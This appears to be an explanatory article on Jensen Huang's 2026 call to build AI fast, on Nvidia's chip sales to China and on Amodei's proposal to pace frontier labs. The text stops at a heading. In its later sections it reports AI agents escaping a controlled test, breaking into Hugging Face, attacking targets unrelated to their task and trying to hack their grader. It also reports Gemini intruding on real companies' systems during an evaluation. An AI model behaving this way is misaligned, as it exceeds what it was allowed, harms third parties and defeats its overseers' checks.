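# Jensen Huang's September 2026 call to build AI "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else"

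## Huang, Nvidia and the dispute over AI speed

In September 2026, CBS News asked Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the US chipmaker Nvidia, whether AI progress should slow down and whether slowing might make the United States lose ground to China. Huang replied, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

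The question arose from a dispute within the industry. Shortly before the interview, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had urged the leading AI labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models) to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI then supported some form of the idea. Huang, whose company supplies much of the labs' hardware, opposed it. On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned.

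### Nvidia's place in the supply chain

Huang studied electrical engineering at Oregon State University and Stanford, and worked at the chip companies LSI Logic and Advanced Micro Devices, according to Cisco's event page *The AI Factory*. He co-founded Nvidia in 1993, and by 2026 he had run it for 33 years and taken on a political role. He travelled to Beijing with President Trump, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. His public campaign against predictions of catastrophe led Axios to title a 2026 article *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*.

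Nvidia's early customers were mostly people who played computer games. They bought its graphics processing units, or GPUs, to draw game scenes smoothly. Drawing a scene means doing similar arithmetic for a great many pixels at once, so a GPU does thousands of small calculations in parallel, while an ordinary processor does a few at a time. Training an AI model requires the same kind of work. A model is a very large set of numbers, and training it means repeatedly running examples through those numbers, measuring how far the output is from the right one, and adjusting the numbers slightly to shrink the error. Nearly all of that is multiplication that a GPU can do in parallel.

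The product has changed a good deal since the gaming days. Parekh (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s Pragmatic AI Outlook vs Peers*, quotes Huang telling an investor conference that "one GPU" used to mean a $399 card and now means an $8.5 million system with 2 million parts, and that Nvidia ships thousands of them. (Huang was counting a whole cabinet of linked chips as a single GPU. One such system joins 72 GPUs to 36 ordinary processors.)

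*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Better methods help, but how much AI developers can do still depends on how much compute they have. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A model can lose the label without getting worse, because newer models surpass it. Since each new generation has to beat the last, frontier work tends to need more compute than anything else in AI, which is why it depends on Nvidia.

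Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. It buys from foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs), memory makers, and packaging firms, which join the chips and the memory into one unit. All of these are scarce. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Huang that almost $100 billion in purchase commitments might be Nvidia's real advantage, since a competitor with a good design could still fail to get the memory or factory output to build it. Huang accepted that this was something Nvidia can do that others would find hard. The commitments have since grown, and stood at $390 billion in November 2026, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator.

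Software ties customers to Nvidia too. In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, a conversation from December 2025, Huang described the company as a platform that other people build on. A hospital or a bank can't use a chip until somebody writes applications for it. A customer who switches to another maker's chips may have to rework that software as well as replace the machines.

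Nvidia's biggest customers are the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run very large data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. According to secwatch.observer's summary, they accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's sales in the quarter to late October 2026, and specialist AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses accounted for another $47.5 billion. AI labs commonly rent compute from both hyperscalers and specialist clouds. The labs and clouds depend heavily on Nvidia, but not entirely. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are each building their own chips, as are Anthropic and OpenAI, and start-ups such as Cerebras and Etched sell alternatives. Investors have worried about this competition for years, and Huang was responding to them when he made the remark about the $8.5 million GPU.

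### Why faster building means more sales

A lab that wants a better model sooner can train a larger one, run more experiments at once, or let the model do more computation before it answers. Each option uses more compute, and a lab in a hurry has reason to buy chips now instead of waiting for cheaper ones next year.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, about 93% of the total. Net income was $65.3 billion, more than half of revenue. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) attributed the rise to continued demand for AI infrastructure, and a data-centre share that high leaves little room for another explanation. The data-centre share was similar when Huang spoke to CBS. Nvidia (2026) had most recently reported results on 26 August,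 with revenue of $96.2 billion, including $89.0 billion from data centres.

The forecasts matter at least as much as the results. In late August Nvidia's finance chief told investors to expect revenue growth of roughly 70% in the next financial year, when analysts had forecast 45%. Huang repeated the figure on 10 September. Parekh calculates that it implies revenue of about $400 billion in the current year and about $680 billion in the next. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents* that a week later, at a summit King Charles had convened in Scotland, Huang projected that chip sales would double. Growth on that scale depends on customers continuing to build quickly. Nvidia's $390 billion in supply commitments gives it another reason to need that demand, because it has promised to buy parts for systems it has yet to sell and could still have to pay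 for them if orders slump.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in fast AI development, and Huang had one as its chief executive. A deliberate slowdown in frontier development would probably reduce Nvidia's growth somewhat but not stop it, though the size of the effect is hard to judge. A lab that held back its next model would still need chips to serve users of its current one and to run safety tests.

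Huang's commercial interest also does not settle whether his argument is right, which depends on the evidence. It is a reason to check his factual claims against people who have nothing to sell, though they are not easy to find here. Huang has also questioned the motives of AI leaders who warn of disaster, as Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. At the 10 September conference, he described the alarm over AI and cybersecurity as a way to create demand by creating a problem. The labs do have products to sell and positions to protect, but that does not refute their arguments either.

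Huang's commercial interest can also put him at odds with his customers. In July 2026 he defended the use of Chinese AI models against US labs that were lobbying Washington to shut them out. Those labs included Anthropic and OpenAI, both buyers of Nvidia's chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). Huang argued that free models introduce more people to AI and so enlarge the market. A larger market for AI also means a larger market for chips, whoever makes the models.

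### How fast to develop

Arguments about the speed of AI conflate three decisions: how fast to develop it, when to release it, and what to sell to rivals. Labs make most of the decisions on development and release, while chipmakers and governments decide what is sold abroad. A person can consistently favor moving fast on one decision and slowly, or not at all, on another, as several people in this dispute do.

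Development is the work a lab does before any customer sees a product. Amodei's proposal, *pacing*, applies to this stage. It means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety research and oversight can keep up. A paced lab would keep working and could still sell its existing models.

One reason for wanting to slow development, and not just release, is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. If AI research comes to work this way, the time available for safety work between one generation of models and the next could shrink without anyone deciding to speed up. Informed people disagree about how far this has gone and whether it would accelerate out of control or reach limits.

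The usual objection to pacing is that somebody else won't slow down. *Race dynamics* are the pressure on each developer or country to move faster and take more risk because rivals might get ahead. CBS raised this pressure when it asked about the US position against China. American companies also face it from one another, which is why Amodei addressed his appeal to the leading developers together. A lab that slows down alone falls behind the others and may do little to slow the field.

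### When to release

Huang was cautious about releasing models to customers or the public. "If it's not ready, just hold it back," he said at the Scottish summit, the day before CBS published his call for speed. The following week, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that labs shouldn't ship models they can't control (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that going as fast as possible and never shipping before a product is ready, both from the CBS interview, are separate claims. They are compatible, since a carmaker can push its engineers to design a new model as quickly as possible and still refuse to sell it until the brakes pass inspection. But a commitment to ship only when ready doesn't settle how fast development should go. Dina also recalls that some weeks earlier Huang had said companies should pause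 or pace their work if they felt out of control. That remark concerns development, and it is much closer to Amodei's position than the CBS answer is.

Much of the worry about releasing models concerns *misalignment*, which means a model pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers did not intend. When a manager rewards support staff for closing complaints, some of them learn to close complaints without fixing anything. A developer who trains a model to score well on some measure runs the same risk, and nobody can simply read the model's aims from its millions or billions of numbers.

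A rule about release does not cover harm a model can do before it reaches customers. Google confirmed that its Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity evaluation, after unexpectedly gaining internet access. Google says Gemini halted each intrusion once it recognised that the systems were real, and does not class the episode as misalignment. Withholding a model from release does not protect against accidents in testing, or against recursive self-improvement, which would take place largely inside the labs. People who fear these things want limits on development, which even a sincere promise of careful release does not provide.

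### What to sell to rivals

The decision here concerns chips more than models. *Export controls* are US rules that ban or license the sale of advanced chips to certain countries and buyers. In 2026, for instance, the US government approved licences for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to selected Chinese clients.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in this question, separate from its interest in speed. Huang said in 2025 that export controls had cut the company's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% (Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*, 2025). Yet Nvidia's forecast of about $130 billion in revenue for the quarter after October 2026 assumes no sales of data-centre compute to China. Its current growth comes from outside China, and sales there would add to it. Nvidia could therefore gain a great deal from looser controls even if every American lab slowed down, and it profits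 from fast American development even with the Chinese market closed.

Supporters of controls worry about what a rival will do with the compute. In July 2026 the White House's top science official accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI of training its Kimi model on the output of Anthropic's technology, a practice called distillation, and said that Moonshot had probably used Nvidia chips to do it.

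People who disagree about how fast to develop AI can still agree on strict controls on chip sales to China. Those who want the United States to build as fast as possible may want controls to keep its lead wide, while those who want pacing may want them because a lab with a comfortable lead can more easily slow down. Huang wanted both fast development at home and Nvidia's chips on sale in China, a combination that needs a separate argument.

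## Huang's case for selling AI chips to China, 2022 to summer 2026

Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for selling AI chips to China for years before CBS asked him about the speed of AI development. He said that banning sales would not stop Chinese AI, and that American companies would no longer supply the technology everyone else's software runs on. He added arguments as the US government changed the rules on what Nvidia could sell.

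### The first controls and the chips made to fit them

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exports of the most capable AI chips to China, and to refuse them by default. The rule applied to chips that passed two thresholds, one for how much arithmetic a chip can do and one for how fast it can exchange data with other chips. Exchange speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and chips with slow links spend much of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, passed both.

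Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's processing power but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, putting it under the export limit. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Chinese labs could legally buy both until October 2023, when the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test and judged chips on processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a fraction of the H100's processing power but very fast memory, so it is better suited to running a finished model than to training a new one.

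In May 2023 Huang warned in the Financial Times that Chinese companies would build their own chips if they could not buy American ones. He was not yet much of a presence in Washington. He told the analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025) that for most of Nvidia's history he had never had to think about government. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which would have limited sales of AI chips to most of the world's countries. Huang called it "exactly wrong" for America and said the country would lose the lead the rule was meant to protect.

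### The H20 ban and the American technology stack

The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025, but a month earlier it had told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence for China. Huang told Thompson that Nvidia had written off $5.5 billion of inventory and given up $15 billion of sales, which would have brought in perhaps $3 billion in taxes. He put the whole Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. He said Nvidia couldn't offer a weaker chip instead because there was little left to cut from Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H100 and the H20.

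His objection went beyond lost sales. Huang describes AI as a stack of layers, with energy and chips at the bottom and applications at the top. By *American technology stack*, he means US chips, software and models on which the rest of the world builds. He told Thompson that a widely used chip attracts programmers because their software can reach more customers. The software makes the chip more useful, so more people buy it and more programmers follow. If the United States shuts Nvidia out of China, he argued, Chinese programmers will start the same cycle on another company's chips, and Chinese companies will then spread that platform around the world along with their AI.

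The loop is real and accounts for a good part of Nvidia's success, but China's contribution to it is less certain. Huang told Thompson that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and a little later that half of the developers are in the Chinese market. These claims differ because, as he pointed out himself, many Chinese researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where export controls don't keep them from using Nvidia's chips.

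Thompson asked whether the restrictions had pushed Chinese engineers to get more out of limited memory. Huang said there was no question that they had, but that he had expected China to keep up at every step anyway. His answer didn't address the possibility that Chinese labs would have gone further still with both the ingenuity and the chips. Huang preferred outrunning China to holding it back. "We ought to go faster," he said. Thompson largely agreed, but thought Washington should have concentrated on chipmaking equipment, which is easier to track than chips.

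In July 2025, Washington lifted its ban on H20 sales to China. Huang announced the approval in Beijing, along with a new chip that complied with export rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘doing our best’ to serve China* (Catterall, 2025) reports that after meeting officials there, he said Nvidia was "doing our best" to serve the Chinese market. Geopolitechs also reports that he told Chinese state television the future of the global AI industry would depend heavily on China's engineering, manufacturing and talent.

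The reopening had little effect. The White House asked for 15% of the revenue from the sales, and Beijing then turned against the chip. In late September, the investor Brad Gerstner told Huang on his podcast that China now seemed to be the one refusing to let Nvidia sell (transcribed by Singju Post, 2025). Huang said he was patient and believed China's leaders when they said they wanted an open market and foreign investment, but he had told investors to expect nothing from China.

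In the same conversation, Gerstner told Huang that sceptics thought he just wanted to sell more chips and didn't care what that meant for America. Huang answered that wanting American industry to grow "doesn't make me wrong". He then rejected claims that China could never build AI chips, that it couldn't manufacture, and that it was two or three years behind. "They're nanoseconds behind us," he said.

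The following month, according to Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025), he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero and that it was a mistake not to have Chinese researchers building on American technology. He had put the share at 50% earlier that year. Washington's ban on the H20 started the drop from 50%, but Beijing's resistance kept the share from recovering after July. Huang's argument depends on both governments opening the market, and he could effectively lobby only one of them.

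### "A very good headline"

In November 2025 Huang told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race. The remark was widely reported, and within hours Nvidia published a softer statement in his name. In it, he again described China as nanoseconds behind America and said America had to win by racing ahead and winning over developers worldwide. When John Hamre, the head of the Washington research institute CSIS, asked him about the remark on 3 December, Huang called it "a very good headline" and complained that the press had left out the qualifications. He then went through the AI stack layer by layer.

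| Layer | Huang's comparison at CSIS, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Energy | China has twice as much as the United States and is growing fast, while US supply is flat |
| Chips | The United States is several generations ahead |
| Infrastructure | An AI data centre takes about three years to build in the United States, and China builds far faster |
| Models | The United States leads by about six months at the frontier, and China is well ahead in open-source models, which anyone can download and run |
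| Applications | About 80% of Chinese people would say AI will do more good than harm, and Americans would say the reverse |

This account is more useful than either slogan, and it is hard to reconcile with his remark about nanoseconds. Huang told Hamre in the same conversation that Nvidia brings out a new generation every year, so being several generations ahead in chips means being several years ahead. He gave the poll numbers offhand, as what he expected a poll to find. He still cared a good deal about that last layer, because he believed that the country that applies a technology first and most widely wins, whoever invented it. His example was electricity, which he said Britain invented and the United States built into an industry.

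Huang was concerned about how fast China's chip industry was growing. He said it was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew 20% to 30%. At those rates, an industry a tenth the size of its rival would catch up in about five years. This assumes the doubling continues, which gets harder as an industry grows, and that China's output includes chips good enough to replace Nvidia's.

He also ranked the country's interests. He told Hamre that the government should first keep sensitive and advanced technology from adversaries. Second, American companies should get the best chips before anyone else. Third, Nvidia should compete for everyone else's business, including China's, and use the profits to pay for research. He joked that Nvidia was the first company in history "banned on both sides".

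Washington moved a long way towards Huang's position within weeks. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a Hopper chip several times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department wrote the change into a rule on 13 January 2026. Officials would consider licence applications for chips of that class case by case instead of refusing them by default. A seller had to show that American customers would not go short, have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States, and ship no more than half as much of the product to China as it sold at home. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The terms came fairly close to the order of priorities Huang had given Hamre.

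### Patel's objection: compute becomes capability

In April 2026 Patel argued with Huang for nearly forty minutes about whether Nvidia should sell to China at all. Patel said he was undecided and was playing devil's advocate, as he had when he challenged Amodei's support for export controls.

Patel began with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced days before and was keeping from the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, including one that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system designed to be secure. Patel reasoned that the side with more compute can train such a model sooner and run more copies of it, and a million copies of a model that can hack this well are much more dangerous than a thousand. Because American labs had more compute, he argued, Anthropic trained one first and could give American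 companies about a month to repair their software. He argued that selling chips to China would shorten that head start.

Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of fairly mundane capacity, which China had in abundance. He said China made 60% of the world's mainstream chips and had half of its AI researchers. But mainstream chips go into products such as cars and appliances, so their number is a poor measure of how much AI work a country can do. Peter Wildeford, who writes on AI policy, disputed the claim about Mythos. He said the model had about 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on Amazon's chips, and that Huawei's best chip delivered a third of the performance for 2.5 times the power. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who publishes as thezvi, collected this and other replies in a long critique of the interview, *On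 Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

Even if Huang was right about Mythos, he had not answered Patel's objection. Patel had already granted that China could train such a model eventually. He was worried about when, and about how many copies China could run afterwards. Huang kept arguing in terms of a threshold. He said controls could work only if China had no compute at all, and that China had already passed the level Patel feared. Patel said there was no such level, because every additional chip helps a lab train a better model or run more copies of it. Patel made the stronger argument, but he couldn't say how much a given number of chips would help, which a licensing policy needs to take into account.

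### Can energy and talent make up for chips?

Huang had firmer ground when he turned to electricity. An older chip does the same work for more power. Power is scarce in the United States, he said, so Nvidia has to squeeze the most out of every watt. China has so much that it can link together four or ten times as many old chips and not mind the bill. He said the chips China can make with its 7-nanometre process were essentially equal to Hopper, the generation on which developers had trained most current models. (The nanometre figure is a label for how fine a factory's process is, and lower means newer. Nvidia was moving to 3.)

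Cheap power makes up for inefficient chips, but somebody still has to manufacture them. Patel asked how many Huawei had shipped. Huang said, "A ton. Millions," and pointed to Huawei's record year. When Patel said that Huawei's 910C had only a half to a third of the H200's performance, Huang answered that the Chinese use twice as many. That works if Chinese factories can supply that many. Wildeford doubted they could and put Huawei's output at between 1% and 4% of Chinese demand. Huang gave no figure for Chinese demand, and Huawei's record year doesn't show that China has enough chips.

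He then said that China had empty data centres with the power already connected. If so, those buildings lack chips, and every chip Nvidia sells there would be put to use immediately, which supports his opponents' case. Wildeford, Mowshowitz and Theo Bearman all noticed this, and Bearman added that American builders face long waits for power, cooling equipment and permits. It is also unclear why a country with all the chips it needs would leave those buildings empty.

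He then argued that hardware matters less than people think. He estimated that better transistors bring gains of about 25% a year, while good computer science can bring tenfold gains, and said China has many researchers to find them. But the two kinds of gains multiply, because a lab that learns to do ten times as much with each chip also gets ten times as much from the next chip it buys. Patel thought the quality of China's researchers made the sales more worrying, since compute makes researchers productive, and he said the heads of Chinese labs had told people that compute was holding them back.

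Patel then accused Huang of contradicting himself by claiming both that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips were better and that China would do exactly the same things without them. Huang answered that people with no better choice use what they have. This resolves the contradiction, because a buyer can prefer one chip and make do with another, but it also implies that Chinese labs gain something from Nvidia's chips. Huang preferred to say that the chips were easier to program and had a better ecosystem, but he soon dropped the point. "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" he said, before turning to what America would get in return.

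### What the United States would lose

Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if a new model from DeepSeek, one of China's best-known labs, came out on Huawei's chips first. Patel questioned this, since a downloadable model can run on many kinds of chip and Anthropic runs its own models on three. Huang replied that moving a model to a different chip takes a lot of work and makes it run worse. He argued that customers in the Middle East, Africa or Southeast Asia would want something that works well without modification, so they would buy Huawei's chips if the best free models came from China and ran best on those chips.

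Patel objected that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years and Chinese rivals overtook them anyway. Huang said drivers can change car brands overnight, but computing platforms are hard to replace, and he cited x86 and Arm, the two designs behind most ordinary processors. Wildeford considered this Huang's strongest argument but thought it weighed against selling to China. Programmers everywhere already depend on Nvidia's software, so sales to China would add little to that dependence, while Chinese companies would get better hardware to use as they built their alternative. Huang's argument about export markets also requires China to have chips to spare, but China can't supply its own labs and will not soon equip labs abroad.

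Patel also said that to win customers abroad, Chinese chips made at 7 nanometres would have to compete with Nvidia chips made at 1.6. Huang replied that design mattered more than factories. He said Nvidia's Blackwell was 50 times as good as Hopper, and that better transistors had contributed only about a 75% improvement. On those figures, everything else must have contributed a factor of nearly 29. This was one of the few points in the debate that Mowshowitz accepted. It means that China could make considerable progress without the newest factories, but also that it gains a lot by buying Nvidia's designs.

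The two men disagreed most about what would count as losing. Huang said it was good news when a Chinese developer built a model that ran best on American hardware. Patel asked whether it would still be good news if that model was the next Mythos, and Chinese companies found the vulnerabilities in American software first. "It's not good," said Huang. "So let's not let it happen." When Patel asked how the American hardware underneath would prevent an attack, Huang said there was no guarantee either way. The technology-stack argument explains how America keeps its customers, but not how it would stop a customer from attacking it.

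Huang addressed the danger separately from that argument. He said nobody was proposing to ship everything to China. Nvidia would keep its newest chips, Vera Rubin, for the United States, which would always have the most compute and have it first. He also said that American and Chinese researchers should be talking and that the two countries should agree on what not to use AI for. When Patel asked how the United States could be sure of staying ahead, Huang said it had tons of compute and researchers, and added, "We're racing as fast as we can."

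Patel asked Huang several times to admit that selling the chips could do harm. Each time Huang described the harm of not selling them. He called the comparison with enriched uranium "lousy" and illogical, and said one might as well object to selling electricity. He said American policy had already driven the country's telecommunications equipment makers out of most of the world and was about to do the same to its chip industry. Patel, in turn, paid little attention to how sales would benefit that industry. He rightly asked whether the benefit outweighed the harm, but neither man tried to quantify the comparison.

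### Mowshowitz's critique

Mowshowitz thought the case for selling AI chips to China failed even if AI is an ordinary technology, as Huang believes. He discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, so he has a financial reason to want Huang to succeed.

Mowshowitz's main argument was that chips are scarce, as Huang and Patel had agreed earlier in the interview. Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, so on this view a sale to China takes a chip from an American customer without adding to Nvidia's total sales. Mowshowitz thought Nvidia could compromise by meeting Western demand first and then discussing sales of the rest, but he said Huang opposed that as well. Huang could have answered that electricity limits how many chips America can use, as he had said himself. The January rule also had a condition about American supply, but how well it works depends on whether officials can tell when a shipment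 to China has delayed an American order.

Mowshowitz also doubted that Nvidia could keep a Chinese market if it won one. Beijing wants to make its own chips and has already blocked Nvidia's when that suited it. If Nvidia's sales threatened Huawei's, he expected Beijing to stop them, so the United States would make only the sales that harm it. This is a fundamental objection to the technology-stack argument, and events in 2025 support it. Huang's hope that wisdom would prevail in Beijing did little to answer it.

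Mowshowitz favours talks with China about AI safety, but he said of the proposed dialogue that it was naive to expect a promise not to use AI for cyberattacks to hold when nobody could check it. Chinese labs also publish their best models for anyone to download, so even a government that kept its word could not stop North Korea from using them. He thought it would be easier to agree not to build a dangerous capability than to build it and agree not to use it.

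Mowshowitz was less convincing about Huang's motives. He wrote that Huang cared only about selling chips to China and did not want the United States to win, or at least didn't much care whether it did. But Huang said repeatedly in the interview that he wanted America ahead, and after three decades building a platform, he may well believe that his country's strength depends on it. Mowshowitz himself thought the harshest of the other critics had gone slightly too far. His points about scarcity and Beijing don't depend on his claims about Huang's motives.

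Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, thought that people who expected the leading labs to build AI that matches or surpasses humans in the next few years would side with Patel after the interview, and that everyone else would side with Huang. Mowshowitz agreed that this expectation matters a great deal, but argued that a model like Mythos already made compute a strategic asset, whatever came next. Dean Ball, a policy writer who favours fast development, agreed with Mowshowitz. Ball regretted that Huang had argued so badly, because nearly everyone who works on AI policy supports export controls and few people test the case for them.

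A reader commenting under Mowshowitz's post suggested that China has less reason to attack Taiwan while it can buy the chips made there, and that Huang could hardly say so in public. This argument for selling never came up in the interview. It is more serious than some that Huang did make, though the reader gave no evidence that Chinese leaders think that way.

### From "largely conceded" to the summer of 2026

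By May 2026 Huang had told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, and he blamed the export controls, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang: Nvidia Has ‘Largely Conceded’ China to Huawei* (2026). In the interview that Fox Business reported, he said that the Chinese had all the chips they needed and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting to the rest of the world. He had been predicting something like this since 2023. Huawei's rise is consistent with his argument, but also with the Chinese government being determined to have its own chip industry whatever Washington did.

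In July the argument moved from chips to models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on the 16th, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described in Fortune a panic over cheap Chinese models that could increasingly compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's best. Huang defended those models to Axios on 21 July. 林 (2026) published a Chinese translation of the conversation, *黄仁勋：未来的世界必然是开源与闭源模型并存*, in which Huang dismisses the fear that the models contain a back door to China. He says a company that downloads one can adjust it, add its own safeguards and run it in a sealed-off environment that controls what it can reach. He argues that government should regulate particular uses, such as those in medicine or transport, and not the underlying technology.

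That is a reasonable reply to the worry about data leaking to China. A sealed environment protects less against flaws in the model itself, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain situations, because the code leaves the environment when somebody uses it. Regulating uses also does not help against a hacker who has downloaded the model and does not intend to follow the rules.

Four days later he gave Bloomberg an interview that Chinese media reported as a call to learn from China and cooperate with it. The fullest quotation, a Chinese translation of his English, is in IT之家's *黄仁勋：中国AI注定崛起，原因只有一个* (2026). In it he says that China may train more AI specialists each year than all other countries combined, that talent is the most important ingredient in AI, and that China is therefore bound to produce excellent AI technology. He adds that "we" should continue to learn from them and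 that he is glad so many Chinese researchers have stayed in Silicon Valley. The quotation doesn't mention cooperation, which appears in the summaries by 每经网's *黄仁勋：杰出的人才总会找到出色的答案 中国注定会产出卓越的AI技术* (2026) and 财联社's *黄仁勋、马斯克同日发声，事关中国AI* (2026), but not as a direct quotation. He may well have said it, since he had asked for research dialogue in April.

Huang expected both countries to keep advancing despite any constraints, because great researchers find answers. Export controls are one such constraint, so he was repeating his claim that bans don't stop Chinese AI, though he put it in a friendlier way than he had to Patel.

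In September, on the All-In podcast, Huang returned to the idea he had put to Hamre. According to 林's *黄仁勋播客现场突然接到特朗普电话，怒斥AI末日论纯属瞎编* (2026), he said the real contest was over who makes the best use of AI. Maxwell and Ampère were Europeans, he argued, but America won the industrial revolution by applying their discoveries. He added that whoever downloads an open model owns it and can build on it, so American companies also benefit when a Chinese lab releases one. This is a fairly good argument about prosperity, but it applies less well to the cyberattacks that worried Patel, where one user's gain can be another's loss.

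Later that month, Huang predicted that China would close the gap in chipmaking machines within three to four years, by 2030, because high-volume production is its greatest strength, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). The most important of these machines print circuits onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer circuits. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep them out of China. ChinaTechNews paraphrases Huang without naming the interview, so his exact claim is uncertain, including whether he meant that China would have working machines by then or would be using them to mass-produce advanced chips.

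The difference matters because China has a long way to go. Its leading maker of these machines, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, sells one that uses an older type of ultraviolet light. It has reportedly developed a better one for 28-nanometre chips, but ChinaTechNews notes there is little public evidence of it, and a prototype is far from a machine that runs reliably in a factory. However, Elon Musk, who has no chips to sell to China, also said that summer that China was closer to solving the problem than most people thought.

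Even if Huang's forecast of three or four years proves right, it doesn't settle the argument over export controls. Patel had told him in April that China would no doubt out-manufacture everybody eventually, but that the "few critical years" before then were what mattered, and Huang's forecast covers about that long. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in that time can take the forecast as a reason to keep the controls, while Huang saw it as a reason to get Nvidia back into China while the Chinese still needed it.

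## The labs' calls to slow down and Huang's first replies, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making a model's aims match what its developers intend), replied that people there really did believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces both posts and shows 172 million views for Coxon's.

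*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) had two days earlier quoted Jakub Pachocki, a senior figure at OpenAI, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He did not say how long that was, but he was conceding that his own company could not safely keep up its speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that labs would slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. On 9 September, Axios published a report headlined *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026).

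### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on Saturday 12 September. He asks the labs to pace their work without halting it. They would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

One of his two reasons for changing his mind was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it had become better at building the next generation of AI. He thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

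The other was an incident earlier that summer, in which AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei described a swarm of agents that, without being asked, attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed. The agents also tried to hack the grader, the system that scored their work. The damage was small, but he thought a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

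The incident is good evidence that a group of agents can pursue an aim its developers never gave it. Amodei gave less support for his timeline of 6 to 12 months, which he offered as a worry, without showing a calculation. The timeline will have been wrong if nothing of the kind is possible by September 2027.

Amodei wrote that the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models, by contrast, are capable enough to show what goes wrong and how to fix it, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would be worth having.

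His plan has three steps, which the labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, on its own, and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products.
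3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and find ways to verify that everyone complies.

The first step needs one company to agree, the second needs the industry and probably Congress, and the third needs the Chinese government. Amodei admitted that some steps would be much harder than others. Most of the slowdown would come from the harder steps, since an evaluator based at Anthropic doesn't by itself delay anything.

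### Who would check

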